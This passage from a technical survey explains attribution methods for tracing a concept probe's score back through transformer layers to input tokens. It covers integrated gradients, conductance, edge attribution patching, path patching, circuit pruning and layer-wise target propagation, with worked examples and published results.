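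Two 2026 studies come closer. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* examines how models assemble the meaning of a word from several tokens. It patches components from a prompt where this succeeds into one where it fails, then measures the cosine similarity between an internal vector near the top of the patched model and the vector for the complete word. A patch scores 100% if it closes the whole gap in similarity between the failed and successful runs. This shows that an internal representation can serve as the target of activation patching, but the study measures the effects exactly, so it doesn't test the gradient estimate.

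Palit and colleagues used gradients of a probe score to estimate the effects of sparse features. But they tested these estimates by disabling whole groups of features, which doesn't show how accurate the estimate is for any single feature or token.

The gradient estimate may be more accurate for a concept score than for an output. If the error comes mainly from the network between the patch and the score, it should be smaller for a probe at layer 12 of a 32-layer model, because there are far fewer layers in between. The score also involves no final normalisation or output softmax. However, swapping a token changes its whole embedding, and the estimate has been least accurate for large patches. A researcher can check the accuracy for a particular probe by patching a sample of tokens exactly, which takes one partial forward pass per token, and comparing the results with the gradient estimates.

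## Path-based methods

In the running example, attribution patching overestimates the effect of blanking the insult because it uses the slope of the score at the actual prompt, and the slope shrinks as the insult is gradually blanked out. Averaging the slope over many points between a blank prompt and the actual one corrects for this. The line of intermediate points is called a path, and integrated gradients and the methods derived from it all use one.

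Interpretability researchers also use "path" for a chain of components that carries information from a word to the score, such as an attention head followed by an MLP. Path patching changes the information on one chain without changing the others. Calling this chain a "route" is clearer, because "path" can then refer only to the line of intermediate points.

### Integrated gradients

Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$ and $e_i'$ its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues move all the embeddings together in a straight line from the baseline to the prompt, and multiply each token's total change by its average gradient along the way:

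$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i-e_i')\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial e_i}\big(e'+\alpha(e-e')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

These shares satisfy completeness, and the proof is short. Let $g(\alpha)=S(e'+\alpha(e-e'))$ be the score at a point on the path. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)=\sum_i (e_i-e_i')\cdot\partial S/\partial e_i$. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$S(e)-S(e') = g(1)-g(0) = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i.$$

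Averaging gradients along a path can attribute output to an input even when the function is flat at the end of the path. For $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$, gradients and LRP assign $x$ zero. On the path from a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 in $x$ attributes the whole output of 1 to $x$.

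In the running example, the baseline has both tokens blank, so the path is $a=b=\alpha$. The slope of the score in $b$ is the attention weight on the second token, which falls from 0.50 to 0.25 along the path. Its average is the second token's share:

$$\mathrm{IG}_2=\int_0^1\frac{d\alpha}{3^{\alpha}+1}=1-\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 3}\approx 0.37.$$

The slope in $a$ rises from 2.00 to 3.62, and its average, 2.88, is the first token's share. The two tokens' shares add up to the full score of 3.25 because the blank prompt scores zero.

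Restoring blanked tokens one after the other also follows a path, but one with corners:

| From both tokens blank to both present | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the first token, then the second | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| Restore the second token, then the first | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| Average of the two orders | 2.875 | 0.375 |
| Straight line | 2.88 | 0.37 |

The straight line splits the disputed 0.25 almost in half. The average of the two orders, which is the Shapley value, does so exactly.

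The two methods can disagree much more than this. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Because $x_1$ is the smaller input along the straight line from the baseline, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to it, while Shapley values attribute half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

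The case for the straight line rests on axioms. Path methods are the only ones that always satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and zero attribution for inputs the function doesn't depend on. Of these, only the straight-line method always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that several sets of axioms lead to the same method, but that each fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance. The axioms also don't guarantee good results in practice, since integrated gradients scored low in the LRP deletion tests.

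Linearity is useful for concept scores, though, because the trace of a contrast is simply the difference between the two concepts' traces.

### Baseline and number of steps

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of zero embeddings. A zero vector isn't a word, but they argue that training tends to give less important words smaller embeddings, so zero is the natural choice to represent a word with no importance. They also want the baseline to score close to zero, but a concept score may not be close to zero there.

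"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" tested integrated gradients on two text models, a convolutional classifier and a translation system built on LSTMs, an older recurrent design. Transformers pose an extra problem because normalisation gives the first layer nearly the same vector whether an embedding is at full size or a tenth of it. Much of the change in the score can therefore happen very close to the zero baseline, where evenly spaced steps may miss it.

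Another prompt can serve as the baseline, but it must differ from the original at every token that should receive attribution. If the baseline replaces only the insult in the harassment example, every other token has $e_i-e_i'=0$ and receives zero attribution. By completeness, the insult receives the entire difference between the two prompts' scores, which can be computed from two forward passes alone.

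Software replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the shares within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for the translation system. If the shares don't add up, they advise increasing $m$. In the running example, five evenly spaced points ending at the actual prompt give 3.04 and 0.34. Their total of 3.38 is 4% too high, so it passes the 5% check. A single point halfway along the path does better, with 2.92 and 0.37. The check tests only the accuracy of the integral, not whether the baseline was sensible.

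Each step of integrated gradients takes one forward and one backward pass, up to the probe's layer. The number of passes does not depend on the number of tokens, but 100 steps on a 100-token prompt still take more compute than removing each token in turn. The advantage of integrated gradients on short prompts is that the tokens' shares sum to the difference between the probe's output on the prompt and its output on the baseline.

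### Conductance and the concept layer

A token's share can also be divided among the hidden units that it acts through. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden unit $y$ for input $i$ as

$$\mathrm{Cond}_i^{y}=(e_i-e_i')\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial e_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the output to explain. By the chain rule, $\partial F/\partial e_i$ is the sum of these products over all the units in a layer. The conductances for one token therefore add up to its integrated gradient, and the conductances for all tokens and units in a layer add up to $F(e)-F(e')$. This is conservation from layer to layer, as in LRP, but without special rules for each operation.

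In the running example, if the hidden units are the two tokens' values and the first token's attention logit, the first token's attribution of 2.88 divides into 2.52 through its value and 0.36 through its attention logit. AttnLRP instead splits the product of attention weight and value equally between the two factors. Integrated gradients would also split it equally if both factors grew from zero in proportion, but here the attention weight starts at 0.50.

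The unit $y$ can be the concept score $s=v\cdot h$ at some layer instead of a neuron, with $\partial F/\partial s$ measuring how the output responds to a small step along $v$. The conductance of a token through $s$ is the part of its effect on the output that passes through the concept direction. If the output doesn't depend on that direction, the conductance is zero however high the score is, so conductance distinguishes a concept that the model uses from one that a probe can merely detect. If the concept score is the target, $\partial F/\partial s$ is 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary integrated gradients.

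Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on filters (groups of neurons) in an image classifier, not on concept directions. Using 100 photographs, they measured how well each filter's conductance correlated with the drop in the classifier's score when they disabled that filter. The correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.92 for the simpler method of multiplying activation by gradient. They attribute the higher figure to the test itself, since disabling one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient.

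A second test disabled several filters at once. Disabling the filters with the highest conductance changed the classifier's prediction after 3.7 filters on average. Disabling the top ten filters by internal influence, a competing measure, changed it for only 5 of the 100 images. The paper doesn't report this test for activation times gradient, so the test doesn't show whether conductance or activation times gradient is better.

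Calculating conductance for every token and unit is expensive, which is why they used only 100 images. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that a unit's total conductance over all inputs equals a path integral over the unit's own values:

$$\sum_i\mathrm{Cond}_i^{y}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

Software can estimate this from the activations and gradients at each step. However, the total no longer shows which tokens the contribution came from.

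*Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead integrates between two hidden layers. It scales the activations of one layer from zero to their actual values, projects the resulting activations in a later layer onto a concept vector, and attributes that projection to the earlier layer's concept vectors. The target is therefore a concept score, but the paper tests the method only on ResNet50, an image classifier.

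### Integrated gradients for edges

Conductance measures how much each unit matters but not which later units it acts through. In a transformer, the input to each component $v$ is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so each earlier component $u$ has an edge to $v$. Patching an edge changes only $u$'s contribution to $v$'s input. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLPs, embeddings and output, and exact patching takes one forward pass per edge.

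Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to edges, multiplying the change in $u$'s output between two prompts by the gradient of the score with respect to $v$'s input. It too can miss an important edge if the score is flat at the actual prompt. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore average the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts' embeddings:

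$$\hat I(u\to v)=(z_u'-z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_v}\Big(e'+\tfrac{k}{m}(e-e')\Big).$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the actual prompt and the reference prompt, and $z_v$ is the input to $v$. This method is called EAP-IG, but unlike integrated gradients, it doesn't satisfy completeness. Conductance multiplies each gradient by the change in $u$'s output at that step, whereas EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change. The two agree only if $u$'s output changes at a constant rate or the gradient stays constant.

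Hanna and colleagues used the estimates to find circuits, which are small sets of edges that reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. They tested each circuit by replacing the activations on all other edges with values from the reference prompt. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges, because EAP missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. EAP-IG found that edge. On IOI, circuits from both methods recovered about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from exact patching recovered more than 80%.

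EAP-IG succeeds because it ranks the top 50 or so edges better than EAP does, and those edges matter most for a circuit. But its estimation errors were about as large as EAP's, and its overall ranking of the edges agreed less well with exact patching.

The intermediate points also seem to matter little. Averaging the gradients at just the two original prompts worked about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. EAP-IG needed only three steps, and using 50 brought no clear gain. Much of the improvement over EAP must therefore come from using a gradient somewhere other than the actual prompt. In the running example, averaging the gradients at the two ends gives 2.81 and 0.375, which are close to the full integral.

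### A path that avoids flat regions

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *EAP-GP* that the straight-line path used by EAP-IG can pass through flat regions. For one edge in the IOI task, the gradient was close to zero on the first and last fifths of the path, so those sections contributed almost nothing to EAP-IG's average.

EAP-GP uses the model's output to choose each step of its path. It starts at the original activation and measures the distance between the model's output and its output with the reference activation. It then moves the activation in the direction that reduces this distance fastest, and repeats. The final estimate is the average gradient at the points it visited, multiplied by the total change in the activation.

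The table shows how much of GPT-2 Small's performance the circuits recovered with 97.5% of the edges removed, and how long each method took on IOI.

| Method | IOI | Greater-than | Time on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. EAP-GP improved on EAP-IG by only about two points on this task, compared with almost 18 on IOI. EAP-GP's extra running time probably doesn't explain its larger improvement on IOI, since Hanna and colleagues found that more steps don't help EAP-IG.

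EAP-GP doesn't compute a path integral. On a bent path, each gradient has to be multiplied by the movement at that step, but EAP-GP uses the overall change instead. Its update rule also doesn't ensure that the path ends at the reference activation. An estimate of an integral becomes more accurate with more steps, but EAP-GP's circuits sometimes got worse beyond five steps. EAP-GP is better understood as a way of choosing informative places to measure the gradient, and its scores shouldn't be read as shares of a total.

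### Variation between prompts and settings

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much edge estimates and circuits vary. In GPT-2 Small, even the exact effect of an edge varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. For EAP estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, partly because EAP underestimates the effects and a smaller mean makes the same spread proportionally larger.

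Méloux and colleagues tested the stability of EAP-IG's circuits by resampling the prompts 100 times and building a circuit from each sample. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of these circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, giving an index of 0.80. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index under resampling is above 0.8.

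The settings mattered even more. On the greater-than task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they compared circuits from seven versions of EAP and EAP-IG with the most typical of the seven. One circuit shared only three edges out of 35 with the typical one, an index of 0.086. Yet six of the seven circuits, including these two, gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts. Nearly equal performance therefore doesn't show that two circuits use the same edges.

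The index was even lower on IOI, at 0.071, but this is weaker evidence because neither circuit was a good explanation of the model. The circuits had only six and nine edges, and circuits of this kind disagreed with the full model on more than two thirds of prompts.

Traces of different prompts can differ without any of them being wrong, because an insult may reach the probe through different heads depending on its position in the prompt. But the results suggest that tracing a few prompts isn't enough to conclude that certain heads carry toxicity in general. They also suggest repeating a trace with different settings, such as another baseline, before relying on the components it finds.

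### Dividing a probability among layers

A path can run through the layers of the model instead of through blended inputs. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, asks at which layer the model produces the probability of its next word. The calculation applies the final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream after each layer, which is a common technique known as the logit lens. This gives a probability $f(h_L)$ for the word at each chosen layer $L$. The path runs from a baseline vector through each $h_L$ in turn, and the integral over each segment is the difference between its ends:

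$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big[f(h_{L_j})-f(h_{L_{j-1}})\big]=f(h_{\text{final}})-f(h_{\text{base}}).$$

The middle terms cancel, so the layers' shares add up exactly to the change in probability. Conductance adds up to the total within each layer, so adding it across layers would count the same total once per layer.

In Nguyen's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." For the word "capital", the layers up to the twelfth contributed 0.96 of the probability. For "anoi", the second part of "Hanoi", the last of the 16 layers contributed 0.59.

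The default version of IG-Lens calculates each difference directly from its two endpoints, so in effect it subtracts each logit-lens reading from the next, and the integral adds nothing to the result. Nguyen checked that the shares add up, but only proposed a test of whether disabling the layers with the largest shares lowers the probability most.

IG-Lens can't identify which input tokens are responsible because the function $f$ contains no attention. It takes the residual stream at a single position, after attention has combined information from other positions, and treats that vector as fixed. If layer 15 has a large share, a head there may have brought in information about "Vietnam", or an MLP may have processed information that was already present, but the share doesn't distinguish between the two.

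The same subtraction works for a concept score. A layer's share of the score is the direct effect of its attention heads and MLP. Tracing that share back to the input tokens still requires a method that goes through attention.

### Patching one route

Path patching directly measures the effect of a route. In the version from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a researcher chooses a sender, such as an early attention head, and a receiver later in the model. The software records activations on an original prompt and an altered prompt, then reruns the original prompt with the sender's output from the altered prompt. During this rerun, it freezes the other heads at their original values, so the change can reach the receiver only directly or through MLPs, and it saves the receiver's new activation. It then runs the original prompt once more with the saved activation in the receiver and measures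 the change in the model's output.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend this to any set of routes from input to output. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a residual connection around each. Its output is $f_1(f_0(x)+x)+f_0(x)+x$. The input appears four times, once for each route, so it can have four separate copies:

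$$G(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3)=f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0.$$

To test the path through both layers, the software replaces $x_3$ with the altered input and leaves the other copies of the input unchanged. Ordinary patching of $f_0$'s output would also change the $x_1$ term, which bypasses $f_1$.

In the harassment example, this lets us replace the insult with a harmless word only on the route through one head to the position of "platform". *Observable Propagation* (2023) similarly applies path patching to longer routes and scores each route against a chosen measure of the output. A concept score could also be used as the measure.

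In the running example, the two meanings of "path" lead to different numbers:

| Route to the score | Share of the integral | Drop when only this route is blank |
|---|---|---|
| First token, through its value | 2.52 | 3.00 |
| First token, through its attention logit | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Second token, through its value | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Total | 3.25 | 4.00 |

Path patching measures the exact effect of blanking each route, but these effects overlap, so they add up to 4.00 instead of the actual total of 3.25. Conductance divides the 3.25 among the routes, but its shares don't correspond to the result of any experiment on a single route. Path patching is therefore the right method for testing whether a particular head carries the insult to the probe, while conductance is needed to account for the whole score.

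Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a well-known explanation of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated phrase, for example by predicting "athan" after a second "N" in a text about Nathan. In the simplest version of this explanation, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses the mark to find where to copy from. The researchers kept the original input on the paths in this explanation and used a random text on all the other paths through the induction heads of a two-layer model.

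The simple account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding routes for attention to the current token, longer matching phrases, and a general tendency to repeat words raised this to 73.5%. So a plausible route can be real and still leave out most of what a component does.

A high percentage wouldn't show that the list of routes was complete, either. If five routes carry the same information and any three are enough, a test that keeps only three will show no loss. As with attention self-repair, blanking the routes one at a time could also make all of them look unimportant.

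### Why there are so many routes

At each layer, information can pass through the layer or bypass it, so the number of routes doubles with every layer that has a residual connection. Transformers offer more choices. With $H$ attention heads, there are $H+1$ ways past the attention step and two past the MLP, which gives

$$\big(2(H+1)\big)^L$$

routes through $L$ layers. For GPT-2 Small, with 12 heads in each of 12 layers, this is about $10^{17}$, compared with its 32,491 edges. A probe halfway up the model still leaves about 309 million. Counting queries, keys and values separately, or the positions a route visits, would multiply the number further.

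Testing a set of routes together takes much less computation than testing each one separately. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same altered input for every route they consider unimportant, so the software can calculate shared parts once and reuse them. Choosing which sets to test is the difficult part.

Most of the long routes may contribute little. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, found that most of the gradient in a 110-layer residual network came from routes through only 10 to 34 layers. If something similar holds for transformers, a search could start with short routes. But GPT-2 Small has about 515,000 routes through three or fewer heads and MLPs, which is too many to patch individually for every prompt. A practical search has to discard unpromising routes early, for example one layer at a time.

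## Refining the trace one layer at a time

LRP and attribution patching carry a score down to the tokens in one sweep. A staged trace stops along the way, and at each stop the software lists the components that carry the concept, keeps the strongest, and continues from those. The result is a small graph of heads, MLPs and token positions that a person can read. The risk is that anything dropped at one stop is missing from every stop below it.

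### What each component wrote

The first step needs no approximation. Every head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream is a sum, and the dot product of each term with $v$ gives that term's direct contribution:

$$S = v\cdot e_t + \sum_{l\le\ell}\Big(\sum_h v\cdot a^{l,h}_t + v\cdot m^{l}_t\Big).$$

Here $e_t$ is the token's embedding, and $a^{l,h}_t$ and $m^l_t$ are the outputs of head $h$ and the MLP in layer $l$ at position $t$. A toxicity score of 3.0 might be the sum of 0.2 from the embedding, 2.6 from one head, −0.7 from another and 0.9 from everything else.

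A head's contribution divides further, by the positions it read from:

$$v\cdot a^{h}_t = \sum_{j\le t}\alpha^{h}_{tj}\;N(x_j)\cdot v^{h}, \qquad v^{h} = W_V^{h}W_O^{h}\,v.$$

Each term is a smaller concept score, with a new direction $v^h$, an earlier position $j$ and a lower layer, so we can repeat the same step further down. Like CP-LRP, the equation holds the attention weights constant, so it gives the same shares in the running example, 3.00 and 0.25.

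Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, use a version of this first step to find the heads associated with a concept. Their method, SAMD, takes the cosine between each head's output and the concept vector, averages it over a set $D$ of prompts that express the concept, and keeps the $K$ heads with the highest averages:

$$\text{score}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p\in D}\cos\big(a^{l,h}(p),\,v\big).$$

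For "French", five of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B-it stood out. When Su and colleagues reversed the sign of those heads' output, the share of 3,188 French questions that the model answered in French fell from 85% to 1.7%. As a side effect, the same change to the "San Francisco" heads made the model list New York City and London as cities in California. Su and colleagues suspect that the "San Francisco" concept vector covers more than San Francisco.

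However, SAMD ranks heads by cosine, which ignores the length of a head's output. A head whose output has length 0.1 and a cosine of 0.9 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 adds 3, yet SAMD ranks the first head higher. SAMD also leaves out MLPs, and its averages show where the model usually writes a concept rather than how one particular insult reached the probe.

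All five French heads were in layer 15 or later, out of 26. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that models work in English and translate near the end. But SAMD measures only direct contributions, so it would miss a layer 5 head that detected French and passed the information on through other heads without writing anything along the concept vector.

### The loop

Repeating the first step gives a general algorithm:

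1. Start with one target, the direction $v$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Its amount is $S$.
2. Take the target in the highest layer and divide its amount among the embedding, the heads (by source position) and the MLPs that wrote to the stream there.
3. Drop every contribution smaller than a threshold $\tau$, and add the dropped amount to a running total.
4. Turn each remaining contribution into a new target. For a head that read from position $j$, the new target is $v^h$ at position $j$, scaled by the attention weight, in the stream as it entered that head's layer.
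5. Repeat from step 2 until only embeddings are left. A token's share is the total amount that reached its embedding.

Step 4 is hardest for MLPs because their output isn't a weighted sum of their input. Tracing through an MLP requires either a rule for the nonlinear part, such as the one LRP uses, or a different choice of units, such as sparse features. Attention also requires extra targets if the trace should include how tokens influenced the queries and keys.

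### Letting relevance through chosen units

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) adds a filter to LRP. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, let relevance continue downward from a unit $j$ only if it belongs to a chosen set $\theta$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,j\in\theta\,]\cdot R_j.$$

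Here $z_{ij}$ is unit $i$'s contribution to the input $z_j$ of unit $j$, and the middle factor is 1 for chosen units and 0 for the rest. A researcher can start from the score for "dog", trace it back through only the channel that responds to fur, and see which fur in the photograph contributed to it. The researcher can choose the units by hand or take the most relevant ones in each layer.

The same calculation shows which lower-layer features contribute to a unit's activation. In the image classifier VGG-16, one channel responds to animals on branches. For a photograph of a bee-eater, the calculation traced this channel's relevance to lower channels for horizontal wood, knobby brown textures, and colourful feathers and threads. An ordinary heatmap might highlight the same bird and branch, but it wouldn't show which of their properties the model detected.

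A user study suggests that this extra detail helps. Participants judged from an explanation whether a black border around a picture had influenced the classifier. With CRP, they recognised 89% of the cases where it had and 73% of those where it hadn't. With integrated gradients, the figures were 54% and 50%, close to guessing, although those participants reported the highest confidence. Participants rated CRP the least clear of the methods. Only the CRP explanations included example images for each unit, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the intermediate steps.

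CRP's tests treated each channel as a concept. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) describes extending the filter to concept directions as trivial in principle, but its experiments also used single channels.

*Head-CRP*, a set of slides on vision transformers, uses attention heads as the units and ranks them by relevance. According to the slides, heads in the last block always dominate the ranking unless the software rescales relevance within each layer, because the backward pass starts in that block. If the trace starts from a concept score instead, using a single cut-off to choose the strongest heads in all layers could similarly favour those closest to the probe.

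### Routes and pruning

Information flow routes need only a forward pass. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, treat each position's vector, after each attention step and each MLP, as a node in a graph. A node's vector $y$ is the sum of the vectors $z_1,\dots,z_m$ that flowed into it, and the importance of each depends on how close it is to the sum:

$$\mathrm{prox}(z_j,y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j-y\rVert_1,\;0\big),\qquad \mathrm{importance}(z_j,y)=\frac{\mathrm{prox}(z_j,y)}{\sum_k \mathrm{prox}(z_k,y)}.$$

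The notation $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The algorithm starts at the top node, keeps the edges whose importance exceeds $\tau$, moves to the nodes at their lower ends and repeats.

The method needs no reference prompt, so it also finds heads that matter for almost any text, such as those that attend to the previous token. Ferrando and Voita remove these general heads by comparing the routes with those for a contrasting prompt. *The Same But Different* (2024) applied both information flow routes and path patching to multilingual models, and found that the routes tend to include more generic components and form larger circuits than path patching does.

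A more serious problem for a concept score is that the formula compares each contribution with the whole vector $y$, so the concept direction doesn't affect which edges the method keeps. A toxicity probe and a French probe at the same position would get identical routes. To trace a concept, the method would have to measure contributions along the current target direction, as in the loop above.

ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), measures the effect of removing each edge instead of estimating its importance. In GPT-2 Small, it starts with all of the roughly 32,000 edges and works from the output towards the input. It patches each edge in turn and removes it permanently if the KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions are from the full model's, rises by less than $\tau$. On the greater-than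 task, 68 edges remained, all of which earlier manual work had found. A concept trace could use the change in $S$ instead of the KL divergence.

ACDC runs each test on the graph as pruned so far, which helps with backup components. If two heads carry the same information and ACDC has already removed one, removing the other has a large effect, so ACDC keeps it. The order of the tests determines which head remains, and Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed the result in one of their tasks.

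ACDC is slow because it needs many runs. Ferrando and Voita report that it took 8 minutes on 50 IOI prompts, while their method took 5 seconds. Each removal may also raise the divergence by almost $\tau$, so a thousand removals could raise it by almost $1000\tau$.

### Passing down a direction

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) stops at every layer but drops nothing. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, start from a word's vector in the output matrix and turn it into an "effective target" for each layer and position below:

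$$t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = t^{(l+1)} + g_{\text{MLP}}^{(l)}\big(t^{(l+1)}\big),\qquad t^{(l)} = t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + g_{\text{att}}^{(l)}\big(t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big).$$

The first term in each equation comes from the residual connection. The functions $g$ carry the target back through the MLP and the attention heads. For a concept score, the starting vector would be $v$, which a head's value path turns into the direction $v^h$ from the first step, multiplied by the attention weight. The dot product of an effective target with the activation at the same point in the model estimates that activation's total contribution, both direct and through later layers.

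LTP gives the three paths through each attention head weights that add up to 1. By default, the value gets one half, and the query and the key get a quarter each. In a gated MLP, the two paths get one half each. LTP takes its softmax rule from AttnLRP. With these defaults, its formulas appear to be equivalent to AttnLRP's, although LTP passes down vectors instead of relevances. In the running example, LTP gives the two tokens 1.65 and 0.125, the same values AttnLRP gives them when the query isn't fixed.

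Jantsch and colleagues didn't test AttnLRP. To compare LTP with other methods, they measured the probability of the correct next word twice, first keeping only the highest-ranked tokens and then blanking only those tokens. The table shows the difference between the two results for Llama-3.1-8B. A higher difference is better.

| Method | Factual recall | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
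| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Information flow routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

LTP's lead was small on reading comprehension, where the answer lies in one short passage, and large on film reviews, where many words carry the sentiment. The film-review task is the closest of the three to tracing a concept.

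Information flow routes did worse than a random ranking on two of the three tasks, but this result depends on the test. *DeltaTrace* compared methods on whole responses from Qwen3-8B. On all 13 tasks, removing the tokens ranked highest by information flow routes lowered the likelihood of the responses more than removing those ranked highest by AttnLRP.

Jantsch and colleagues also checked LTP's scores for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B against activation patching on the IOI task. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods' top 20 lists shared 14 heads. On the reading-comprehension data, LTP took 129 seconds and activation patching 5,371.

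The best path weights depend on whether the trace is ranking tokens or ranking heads and neurons. Token rankings were best with 50–70% of the weight on the paths that carry content (the values and their counterpart in the MLP). Rankings of heads and neurons were best with only about 20% on those paths and the rest on the queries, keys and gates. The even split is a compromise, so a trace that uses it for both will probably not produce the best ranking of either.

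### What a threshold loses

Suppose a trace keeps the strongest contributors at each layer, which together hold 90% of the amount that arrived there. After two layers, 81% of the score is left. After 20 layers, the remainder is

$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12,$$

so the tokens at the bottom divide only 12% of the score among them. Keeping 99% at each layer would leave 82%. To finish with 90%, the trace would have to keep about 99.5% each time.

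Tracing through fewer stages preserves more of the amount. The first step goes straight to whichever component wrote to the stream, however far down it is, so a route through three heads involves only a few cuts, even in a deep model. If each of three cuts keeps 90%, 73% of the amount remains.

Some methods rescale the contributions they keep so that they add up to 100%, as Ferrando and Voita do for attention edges. Rescaling hides the loss, and the final shares are accurate only if the dropped contributions came from the same tokens in the same proportions as the kept ones. That is unlikely if the evidence is spread out. For example, if 50 heads contribute 2% each, a 4% threshold removes all of them.

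LTP has no threshold, but it loses some of the score too. The hidden bias in its softmax rule absorbs about 2.3% per layer, which Jantsch and colleagues describe as a small proportion. Over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, their main test model, this adds up to 74%. That is close to the average gap they report between the tokens' total and the logit, 73% of the logit, which means only about a quarter of the logit reaches the tokens. A concept score halfway up the model should lose less.

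Contributions that cancel each other cause a different problem. Suppose three components contribute 7, −6 and 2 to a score of 3. A trace that keeps only the largest contribution accounts for 7, and one that keeps only the positive contributions accounts for 9, both more than the whole score. Applied to these single numbers, the formula for information flow routes gives 100% of the importance to the 2. The 7 and the −6 get none because both are further from the total than zero is. Such extreme results should be rarer with long vectors, but the formula still gives no importance to a vector that mostly opposes the sum.

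Cancellation can also happen inside a component. A head might read +5 from an insult and −4.9 from an apology, a net contribution of 0.1. A threshold on the net contribution would drop the head, and both words with it, whereas a full sweep would carry both amounts down to the tokens. A staged trace can keep both words by applying the threshold to each source position's contribution before summing.

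Pruning has a similar problem. If ACDC scores graphs by task performance, removing a component that works against the task looks like an improvement. When Conmy and colleagues measured the difference between two logits on IOI, ACDC missed the heads that lower the correct answer's score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. A concept trace should use the absolute change in $S$. Otherwise, ACDC would remove the routes that carry calming words.

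### Evidence that passes through generated words

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a probe may read a position after that reasoning. Suppose a model reads the harassment report, writes "the quoted message is abusive", and then answers. A trace of the toxicity score in the answer may end at the model's own word "abusive". To get back to the insult, we need a second trace to find out why the model wrote that word. Its target is the word's logit or log probability, because choosing a word is a discrete step with no gradient.

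FlashTrace, from *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), repeats the trace in this way, and even a single repetition made its attributions more faithful. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) builds a graph from attention weights and keeps the flow that leads to the answer. This method requires the answer's location to be known, and very long contexts may make the graph noisier.

Following only the strongest paths through the reasoning can miss important evidence. *Tracing the Evidence* gives an example from a model that takes images and text, where a police officer's cap supported the response through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Among 176 image patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct contribution, 51st when the trace followed the strongest path, and 2nd when it added up all the paths.

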